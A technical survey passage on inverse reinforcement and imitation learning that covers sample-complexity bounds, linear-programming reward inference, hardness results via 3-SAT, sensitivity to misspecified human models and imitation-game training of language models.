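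### Demonstrations without actions

The learner has to practice when it can't see what the expert did. A video of a car shows where it went but not how the driver moved the pedals. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies this case in discounted linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features. The learner gets only the reward features of the states and actions that the expert visited.

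In a problem with no last step, an exploration bonus can feed on itself. High value estimates call for large bonuses, which raise the estimates further. Many algorithms cap the estimates, but the resulting policies are awkward to store in a large environment. Moulin and colleagues instead add an imaginary "heaven" state that pays the maximum reward forever. When the learner updates its Q-values, it pretends that an action leads to heaven with probability

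$$p^+=\frac{1}{1+e^{\omega-\alpha b}},$$

where b is the usual bonus and α and ω are constants. For an unfamiliar action, $p^+$ is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the highest possible value. For a familiar one, $p^+$ is close to 0 and the data decide. The estimates stay bounded without a cap, and a vector of length d and a d × d matrix are enough to store the policy.

For imitation, the reward player adjusts its feature weights by gradient steps. With H now standing for 1/(1 − γ) and W for the largest allowed length of the weight vector, the algorithm needs on the order of

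$$\frac{d^3H^{9/2}\log A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{W^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ single samples from the expert}.$$

Episode lengths are random and average H steps. With d = 10, γ = 0.95, A = 4, W = 1 and ε = 0.1, the counts are about 100 billion episodes and 40,000 expert samples. Neither count depends explicitly on the number of states.

Moulin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use fewer expert samples, apart from constants and logarithms, even if the expert is deterministic. This is because an expert may spend only slightly more time in the good state than in the bad one, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to tell which is which. They also prove that even with unlimited expert data, a learner needs at least $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 400,000 in the example. The learner may know exactly which state the expert prefers but still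 has to find the action that keeps it there. Moulin and colleagues expect that better analysis or small changes to the algorithm could narrow the gap between 400,000 and 100 billion. They report no experiments.

### Why the tree stays exponential

OAL's bound isn't useful for the tree with one rewarded leaf, where S grows exponentially with H. With 4 branches, 20 levels and ε = 0.5, the formula gives more than $10^{30}$ episodes, compared with the roughly one trillion needed to visit every leaf.

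Deliberate exploration helps when many action sequences lead through few states. In a corridor of 40 rooms with 40 steps per episode, a robot that chooses each action by coin flip completes the expert's route about once in a trillion episodes. OAL's formula for ε = 1 gives 8 billion episodes, and its advantage over coin flipping grows with each added room.

Algorithms for large environments replace S with other measures of complexity, but these can also be exponential in H on the tree. MB-AIL, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees*, keeps a list $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate transition models. After each episode, it discards the models that fit the data much worse than the best one. It then picks the remaining model and the policy that together give the highest value under the current reward, which is optimism without a bonus. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, it needs on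 the order of $\sigma^2 d_E\log|\mathcal{P}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where σ² measures how much the total reward varies by chance. The dimension $d_E$ is roughly the number of times a model that has predicted correctly so far can still be wrong somewhere new. If the branches at every node of the tree can lead anywhere on the next level, a model can fail this way at every node, so $d_E$ is exponential in H.

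In experiments, a practical version of MB-AIL matched or beat existing methods in sample efficiency. The exact algorithm would have to search over every pair of policy and model in each round.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

MB-AIL also shows another way that practice can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. It needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the list of candidate rewards and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance under the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for cloning, with the list of candidate policies Π in place of $\mathcal{R}$. There are $4^{100}$ ways to choose one of 4 actions in each of 100 states, so log|Π| is about 139. With 1,000 candidate rewards, log|$\mathcal{R}$| is about 7, and the learner needs roughly a twentieth of the demonstrations. The saving depends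 on having a short list that contains the true reward.

A 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour makes clear how much the choice of rewards matters. Suppose the reward player may only choose rewards of the form

$$f_h(s,a)=\beta\log p_h(a|s),$$

where p is one of the candidate policies, and the policy player gets the usual entropy bonus with temperature β. The best response to such a reward is always p itself, whatever the transitions are. The policy player therefore has nothing to explore, and the game reduces to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. Exploration becomes necessary only with rewards whose best policy depends on where actions lead, such as a point for reaching the charger.

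## How much computation is needed when the environment is known?

If the learner already has the exact transition probabilities and the expert's exact policy, it needs no samples, so the lower bounds of Metelli and colleagues no longer matter. Tabular problems then require surprisingly little computation. The computation becomes intractable when there are too many states to list or when the agent can't see which state it is in.

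### Finding a reward is a linear programme

A linear programme looks for numbers that maximise a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can do this in polynomial time. To find a feasible reward, take the rewards $r_h(s,a)$ and the expert's values $V_h(s)$ as the unknowns and require

$$r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\;\begin{cases}=V_h(s)&\text{if the expert plays } a,\\ \le V_h(s)&\text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

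with $V_{H+1}=0$ and every reward between −1 and 1. With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 20, there are 8,000 rewards and 2,000 values, so 10,000 variables. A deterministic expert gives 2,000 equations and 6,000 inequalities, and the limits on the rewards add 16,000 simple bounds. An ordinary solver can handle a problem of this size.

If any feasible reward will do, though, no solver is needed. A reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for every other action is feasible in any environment, because the expert's total is 0 and no policy can get more. The explicit formula from the second section is nearly as easy to use. Turning any choice of values and penalties into a reward takes about S²AH = 800,000 multiplications, plus a rescaling if some entries are too large.

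A linear programme is useful when the user wants a particular kind of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looks for one that makes the other actions as bad as possible compared with the expert's. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the reward, without which the objective could grow without limit, and a penalty on its total size, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) adds a linear normalisation to exclude trivial solutions. In the tabular case, we could require the penalties for all the avoided actions to add up to 1. That excludes the zero reward and all its shaped versions, but it still allows a scaled-down version of the 0 and −1 reward, which only restates the expert's policy.

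Kamoutsi and colleagues also use the textbook definition of optimality, which depends only on the total reward from the start state $s_1$. If V satisfies the inequality above for every action, including the expert's, then $V_1(s_1)$ is at least as much as any policy can collect from $s_1$. An expert whose total equals $V_1(s_1)$ must therefore be optimal. This one equation replaces 2,000, and the learner needs to know only how often the expert takes each action in each state at each step.

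### How many times must the learner plan?

The two classic apprenticeship algorithms instead plan for a new reward in every round. The reward is again a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1. Both papers study discounted problems, and here H replaces 1/(1 − γ).

The projection method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps a mixture of all the policies found so far. Let e be the vector of differences between the expert's feature totals and the mixture's. The method uses e as the reward weights, finds the best policy for them, and adds as much of that policy to the mixture as brings it closest to the expert. According to the published bound, the distance falls below ε after on the order of

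$$\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{kH}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. A short argument removes the logarithm. Let v be the new policy's feature totals minus the mixture's. The new policy is optimal for the weights e, so it scores at least as well as the expert, which means that $e\cdot v\ge\|e\|^2$. Moving the best distance along v leaves a squared gap of

$$\|e\|^2-\frac{(e\cdot v)^2}{\|v\|^2}\;\le\;\|e\|^2-\frac{\|e\|^4}{kH^2},$$

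because each of the k entries of v is at most H in size. Repeating this step brings the squared gap below $kH^2/n$ after n rounds, so $kH^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough.

Syed and Schapire instead keep one weight per feature. After each round, they shift weight towards the features on which the learner did worse than the expert. If every step of the calculation is exact, their theorem asks for

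$$\frac{81\,H^2\ln k}{2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. To see why k appears only inside a logarithm, scale the learner's lead over the expert on each feature to a score between 0 and 1. Start every weight at 1, and multiply it by $e^{-\eta g}$ after a round with score g, where η is a step size. If feature i has total score $G_i$ after T rounds, its weight is $e^{-\eta G_i}$. That can't exceed the sum of all the weights, which started at k. A standard inequality puts the sum at no more than $k\,e^{-\eta G+\eta^2T/8}$, where G adds up the weighted average scores from all the rounds. Taking logarithms gives

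$$G-G_i\;\le\;\frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The planner keeps the weighted average at least as high as the expert's in every round, so no single feature can fall far behind over many rounds.

The projection method shrinks the combined gap over all k features, while Syed and Schapire's method controls only the largest gap in any single feature. Controlling that gap is enough, as explained in the section on demonstrations.

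With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 20, planning backwards from the last step takes S²AH = 800,000 multiplications. Computing how often the new policy visits each state takes another 200,000. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second therefore needs about a millisecond per round. The table uses ε = 0.1. Its feature count for Syed and Schapire's method includes each feature, its negative and a zero feature, which is how they allow negative weights.

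| Method | Rounds, k = 10 | Rounds, k = 100 | Time, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, without the logarithm | 400,000 | 4 million | 67 minutes |
| Multiplicative weights, published constant | 4.9 million | 8.6 million | 2.4 hours |
| Multiplicative weights, best step size | 240,000 | 420,000 | 7 minutes |

When the number of features, k, grows tenfold, the projection method needs ten times as many rounds, while multiplicative weights needs fewer than twice as many. With the published constant, however, the bound for multiplicative weights is smaller only once k reaches about 250.

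All these counts are pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng plotted only 30 rounds for their grid with 64 regions. In that grid exactly one feature is active at a time, so $\|v\|^2$ is at most 2H² instead of 64H², which cuts the bound by a factor of 32. The S² in the operation count for planning is also too high for most environments, because it assumes any state can follow any other.

### Replacing the loop with one linear programme

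Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, remove the loop. Their unknowns are the visit frequencies, which earlier sections wrote as $d_h(s,a)$ and which are $x_h(s,a)$ here. For episodes of H steps, their programme becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{B,\,x\ge0}\;\;&B\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&B\le\sum_{h,s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x_h(s,a)-\mu^E_i\quad\text{for each feature } i,\\ &\sum_a x_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}x_{h-1}(s',a')\,p_{h-1}(s|s',a')\quad\text{for each } s \text{ and } h\ge2,\end{aligned}$$

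with the frequencies at step 1 matching the start state. Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\mu^E_i$ is the expert's total for it. The last condition says that the agent enters each state as often as it acts there. Any x that satisfies it belongs to some policy, which plays a with probability $x_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x_h(s,a')$. B is the learner's lead over the expert on its worst feature, and it can't end up negative, since the learner could copy the expert.

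The example needs 8,001 variables, 2,000 flow equations and k inequalities. Syed and colleagues quote a worst-case time of order $n^{3.5}$ for a typical solver, where n bounds the number of variables and constraints. That comes to about 13 hours, longer than any time in the table, but solvers usually run much faster than their worst-case bounds. Greater precision also adds little to a linear programme's running time, which depends mainly on its size and the number of digits, whereas halving ε quadruples the number of rounds in the loops.

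The solver also finds a reward. Along with x, it returns a non-negative multiplier for each of the k inequalities, and the multipliers add up to 1. Used as reward weights, they make the learner's policy optimal, and the expert's return is exactly B lower than the learner's. If B is zero, the expert is optimal too, so the weights give a feasible reward. If B is positive, no reward with non-negative weights that add up to 1 makes the expert optimal.

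Syed and colleagues timed both approaches on grids, stopping when the learner reached 95% of the expert's value. The loop in this table plans by policy iteration, and the times are averages over 10 trials.

| Grid | Features | Loop | Single linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 s | 11 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 s | 589 s |

The single programme's speed advantage over the loop was greatest when there were many features. With 64 features, its running time grew faster with grid size than the loop's, so the advantage shrank on larger grids.

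The linear programme also did worse than the loop in a driving simulator where each expert was good at only one of speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. For randomly chosen true weights, the loop's policies scored 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74 on average, compared with 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12 for the linear programme's. Both methods still beat the experts. Many policies can share the best possible worst-feature lead, and nothing in the programme favours one that also does well on the other features.

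### Where polynomial time ends

A robot that controls 30 on/off switches has only 30 variables to track, but these can combine into more than a billion states. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the computation needed for planning grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

A small example shows that better planning algorithms can't avoid this in general. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of on/off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". It has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. In the example, the agent can either stop at once for a reward of 1/2, or set the switches one by one and earn 1 if the final setting meets every condition. A perfect planner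 would choose to set the switches only when some setting meets every condition, so perfect planning is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

Part of IRL itself, not just a subroutine, is hard for the same reason. Suppose the expert stops at once. The reward above explains this behavior only if no setting of the variables meets all the conditions, so testing whether a given reward is feasible is also as hard as 3-SAT. Finding some feasible reward remains easy, since a reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other works here too.

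**Partial observability** causes the same difficulty with far fewer states. Suppose the environment picks one of the formula's m conditions at random, without revealing it, and gives the agent a reward of 1 if its setting meets that condition. The hidden state only has to record which condition was picked and whether the agent has met it yet, so 1,000 conditions need about 2,000 states. Because the agent can't see which condition was picked, it has to satisfy all of them to be sure of the reward. If it can also stop at once for a reward of $1-\frac{1}{2m}$, stopping is optimal exactly when the formula has no solution. Planning and testing a reward are therefore both hard, though they would be easy if the agent could see the state, because it would only need to satisfy the condition that was picked.

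In the third case, the learner needs few samples but still can't compute the answer quickly. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the optimal values, V* and Q*, are both linear in d known features. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough. The paper proves that no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of optimal in time polynomial in d, unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists expect.

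Their proof uses 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution. Each state is a complete setting of the switches, and the agent sees one condition that the setting breaks. Each of its three actions flips one of the three switches in that condition. At least one of those switches must differ from the solution, so some action always leads closer to it. Reaching the solution earns a large reward, while the other rewards are so rare that a polynomial-time algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros. The problem remains hard with two actions and deterministic moves. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the lower bound to exponential in the feature dimension and the horizon, under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

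These two theorems cover reinforcement learning without an expert. They show that the planning call inside an IRL loop is hard in the worst case, but neither proves that IRL itself is hard in this class. In Kane and colleagues' environment, an expert's demonstration would end at the solution, and a learner could copy that demonstration. Dual IRL needs only a response as good as the expert's in each round (see the section on imitation games), so a learner that uses the demonstration may never have to solve the hard problem.

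### How to store an infinite set of rewards

*Reward Compatibility* argues that no practical algorithm can output every reward in the feasible set, because there are infinitely many. It therefore calls the set "a mere theoretical tool". That is right if the output has to be a list. Even a list of just the set's corners would be too long. With one step, 100 states and 4 actions, each state has 9 possible corners, because either all four rewards are −1, or the expert's action gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 or −1. The whole set therefore has $9^{100}$ corners, more than $10^{95}$.

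The inequalities that define the same set take up very little space. This one-step problem has 300 of them, plus the bounds on the rewards. For the 20-step problem, the learner can store 800,000 transition probabilities and 2,000 expert actions, and construct any inequality from them when needed. A solver can then search the whole set for, say, the reward closest to the user's guess.

The alternative is a membership test, like the one IRLO runs on a fixed dataset. When the environment is known, the learner only has to plan for the user's reward and check whether the expert does as well as the best policy. Each test takes about a million multiplications in the 20-step example. *Reward Compatibility* grades the rewards that fail by the size of the expert's shortfall. The test doesn't need a list of inequalities, so it can still work in a large environment if planning there is feasible.

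The learner can also use the test to search for a feasible reward by collecting inequalities. When a reward fails, the planner has found some policy π that beats the expert under it. Every feasible reward r must satisfy $J(\pi,r)\le J(\pi^E,r)$, where J is the average total reward per episode. This inequality is linear in r and excludes the reward that just failed. There is one such inequality for each of the $4^{2000}$ deterministic policies, but the learner only writes down those for the policies the planner finds. Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, adds constraints this way, one policy per round.

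In continuous spaces, even the basic list of inequalities is infinite, with one for every state and action. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict the unknown functions to combinations of finitely many features and enforce the inequalities only at randomly sampled points, which gives a single finite programme with no planning loop. The solution can still violate inequalities at unsampled points. If the functions change at a rate of at most L, a violation of size η must extend over a region about η/L wide. In m dimensions, random sampling needs on the order of $(L/\eta)^m$ points to hit such a region reliably. For L/η = 10, that is about a thousand points in three dimensions and a trillion in twelve.

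## What do the bounds imply for learning human rewards at scale?

The theorems on the feasible set assume that the expert acts optimally in every state, that the learner can query any state, that there are few enough states to list, and that the environment may be the hardest in its class. None of these assumptions describes people very well. Some of the mismatches make the bounds too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

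### Four assumptions about the data

Of the four assumptions, the most optimistic is that the expert is optimal. The sample complexities measure how much data the learner needs to get close to the set of rewards that make the expert optimal. If the expert wasn't optimal, the true reward may lie outside that set, and no number of samples will correct this. Assuming that the expert usually picks the better action is more realistic and can even reduce the data needed, but it is still a guess about how people choose.

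The assumption that answers are available everywhere is also too optimistic. A simulator can put a simulated robot in any state, but large human datasets are usually recordings. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses overhead camera recordings of visitors' paths through a gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Nobody can ask those visitors what they would have done in a corner that none of them entered. The results for fixed datasets suit such recordings better but guarantee little about places the recordings don't cover.

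The bounds are too pessimistic because they count states. A tabular learner treats two camera images that differ by one pixel as unrelated states and has to learn about each from scratch, but people's preferences surely change little between such similar images.

Bounds that hold for the worst environment can also be far too pessimistic. In the Four Paths experiment, AceIRL's guarantee would have required about half a million times as many episodes as the algorithm took to find a good policy. But the worst case covers only environments, not people whose behaviour breaks the model, so even a bound that is far too high may offer no protection against a wrong model of the person.

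### What people have to supply

US-IRL needs far more transitions than expert answers, as the example with 100 states showed. Nearly all of the samples in the minimax bound go to estimating the dynamics, and a simulator can supply these without taking up anyone's time.

Text generation is an extreme case because there are no dynamics to estimate. If the state is the text so far and an action appends one token (a word or piece of a word), the next state is certain. The learner then needs only the human answers, but it needs them in every state, and the number of states grows like $A^H$.

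Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the prompt is fixed, and the person always prefers one particular next token given the text so far. For replies of two tokens, the learner has to ask 50,001 questions, one about the first token and one about the second token for each possible first token. At ten seconds per answer, that takes about six days. Replies of three tokens take 2.5 billion questions and about 790 years. Replies of 100 tokens take about $10^{465}$ questions.

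Nearly all of these questions would be about gibberish. The tabular bounds are uninformative even for texts that people really write, because two people hardly ever write the same 100 tokens, so almost every state in a new text is missing from the data. Cloning's tabular bound on the loss, $SH^2/N$, falls below $H$, the maximum total reward in an episode, only when the learner has more than $SH$ demonstrations.

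The dynamics are known only while the model generates text on its own. If it talks to a user or runs software, the next state also depends on how the user or software responds, which the learner has to estimate.

### Preferences and irrationality look the same from outside

More data also doesn't help a learner that makes no assumptions about how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner can observe only the resulting policy. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

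At least four explanations fit the robot that always moves right in the three-room building:

- It plans perfectly and wants to reach the charger.
- It moves right whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero.
- It looks only one step ahead and gets a point for each move to the right.
- It plans perfectly to get the lowest possible total, and it loses a point for reaching the charger.

The first and last explanations predict the same behaviour in every building, so moving the robot to another building can't distinguish them. Demonstrations from different environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but only if the learner has a model of how the expert chooses, which it lacks here.

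A cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either, because for every policy there is a reward under which the learner's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. In the three-room building, with rewards between −1 and 1, that is at least 3 points out of a possible 6.

When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The second and third explanations above contain little besides the policy, so they are about as short as possible. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are about equally complex. These arguments hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

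It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones. In support, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. If the conjecture is false, preferring simpler explanations might rule out the degenerate ones, but it still couldn't rule out the reversed explanation.

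The learner therefore needs assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of human behaviour with known rewards, so that it can infer rewards directly from behaviour. This avoids an explicit model of the person, but it relies on people pursuing their own goals in much the same way as they pursue the goals in the training examples.

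### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes unlimited data and works out which errors in the learner's model of the expert are harmless. If the learner assumes the expert is optimal, no error is harmless. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value, allows for more errors. With this model, the learner infers a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But if the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the temperature.

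Short-sighted people don't meet even the weaker condition, since their most frequent action may not be the best one. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. In simulations with random MDPs and a driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

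In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure error in the inferred reward with a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if one is the negative of the other. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can change the inferred reward by a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

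The one-state example with actions a and b shows how this happens. An expert who plays a 50.1% of the time prefers a, and one who plays it 49.9% of the time prefers b, so almost identical policies imply opposite rewards. The distance ignores the size of a reward, so a large error can have little practical effect. Here the rewards of the two actions differ by only 0.004 times the temperature, and choosing the wrong action loses almost no reward. The theorem requires the set of possible rewards to include such nearly indifferent cases.

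A slightly wrong discount factor can also produce a large error, of at least 0.5 on this scale. Suppose a person discounts by 0.90 per step but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can add any potential-based shaping term that cancels at 0.91, but at 0.90 about 1% of the potential remains. If the potential is 1,000, that leaves 10 points, which outweighs a true reward of 1. A similar result holds for slightly wrong transition probabilities. A learner that avoids unnecessarily large rewards would probably not choose such a potential. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards could help, provided the set still includes the true one.

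Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They do prove that when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still cause a huge error in the estimated reward. However, this person's behaviour has to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is an unlikely coincidence. Under two further assumptions, the average error has a limit:

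$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here θ* is the vector of true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ is the learner's estimate, and KL is the divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. This assumes that a single θ fits the data best and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c.

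In the one-state example, suppose the reward difference Δ lies between −1 and 1. At temperature 1, where people are moderately noisy, c is about 0.2, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in Δ to about 0.3, which is a useful guarantee. At temperature 0.1, where people are nearly optimal, c is only about 0.0045 and the same divergence gives a limit of 2.1. The guarantee isn't useful there because the limit is larger than the whole range of Δ.

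Hong and colleagues tested the idea with simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position using a model of the player that blended the human policy with a nearly optimal one. The error shrank as the share of the human policy in the blend grew. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and researchers who improve a model of people in practice don't have the correct human policy to blend in.

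Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems no single reward fits best. This hardly matters in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because a reward with only one unknown number cannot include an arbitrary shaping term. The two sets of results are compatible, and they differ largely because the learner in the experiments knows more about the form of the reward.

### Imitation games with language models

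Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with versions of the imitation game. They didn't rely on cloning because their demonstrations are usually finished answers, without the working that a reasoning model writes out first. Cloning the answers teaches the model to skip the working, and maximum likelihood would require summing the probabilities of every possible working that leads to the answer.

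Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a critic that sees the model's answer beside the expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie. A single network, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, serves as both model and critic. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a separate judge that sees the model's answer but not the reasoning behind it. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set.

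The table compares both methods with cloning and with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker. The numbers are percentages of the available score on new problems.

| Task | Cloning | Imitation game | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues, 1.5B model) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems from DeepMath (Cai and colleagues, 7B model) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
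| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues, 4B judge) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reaching a target number in code (Bou and colleagues, 32B judge) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Working out a molecule's formula (Bou and colleagues, 32B judge) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Bou and colleagues trained with the judge for longer than with the checker, so the judge's small leads in the third and fourth rows don't show that a judge is better. Cloning clearly did best on the last task, where writing out the reasoning may matter less.

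*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, and its results are mixed. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a 7B model scored 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for cloning and 89.0% with a checker. On the broader MMLU-Pro test, an 8B model trained with the same version of the method scored 43.3%, below cloning's 47.2%.

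The exponential search from the tree with one rewarded leaf didn't appear in these experiments, probably for two reasons. First, the models started with some ability. Before training, the 1.5B model already solved 2% of the problems about making 24. Second, the judge gives partial credit. In the multiplication task, it tended to score answers higher the closer they were to the right number, whereas a wrong leaf in the tree gives no clue about where to look next. In the molecule task, the judge can still rank the model's attempts at a problem when all of them are wrong, while a checker gives no guidance. Bou and colleagues suggest this is why the judge did better there.

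In two of the experiments, models learn to imitate human writing for which no checker exists. GPT-5 chose poems by Cai and colleagues' 7B model over the expert poems 25% of the time, up from 5.9% after cloning. Bou and colleagues trained a 32B model to write abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone, using a 235B model as the judge. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD then compared real abstracts with generated ones. They mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons, against 44% before training and 21–37% for abstracts by three leading commercial models. Five other language models made this mistake less often, in 35% of comparisons on average.

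The grant abstracts show that a model can imitate people successfully without learning what they want. Real applicants describe preliminary findings, so the trained model does too, but it is given only a title and has to invent them. An applicant who wants to describe real research would reject such an abstract, however convincing it is. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge.

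The judge is a poor candidate for the human reward. If the model matched the reference answers perfectly, the best possible judge would give every answer a probability of 1/2, and this constant reward would make every policy optimal. The feasible-set approach aims for more, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tested it on a language model only at a small scale, on a single graphics processor.

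### Two ways to read the bounds

One reading is that the bounds show how much structure reward inference needs. In the rate for MB-AIL, the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the allowed error is 0.1, and the variance is as large as possible. Ignoring constants, the formula then gives about 2 trillion demonstrations if the reward can be any network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, and about 140,000 if it can be any program of up to 1,000 characters.

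*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewards of the second kind. A language model proposes reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them using expert trajectories. People can read and check the resulting code. The work on wrong models of people also supports this reading. Hong and colleagues got their good results with a reward that had one unknown number, while Skalse and Abate's counterexamples need great freedom in choosing the reward.

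The other reading is that worst-case theory predicts little about practice. The published DeepMath collection has only about 103,000 problems, roughly one 20-millionth of the number the formula gives for a 7B network, yet the imitation game beat cloning by 15 percentage points there. The formula also implies that a larger judge needs more demonstrations, because it can represent more rewards, but in Bou and colleagues' code task the score rose from 71.8% with a 1.7B judge to 87.8% with a 32B one. What a network learned before it saw the demonstrations seems to matter more than how many rewards it can represent, and none of these bounds measure that earlier learning.

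The second reading is more convincing about the number of samples. It doesn't apply to whether the learner has found the right reward, because the language-model experiments test how well a model does the task it was trained on, and many different rewards lead to the same performance on that task. Shaping is also possible in every environment, and the reversed explanation fits every person, so neither problem is limited to worst cases.
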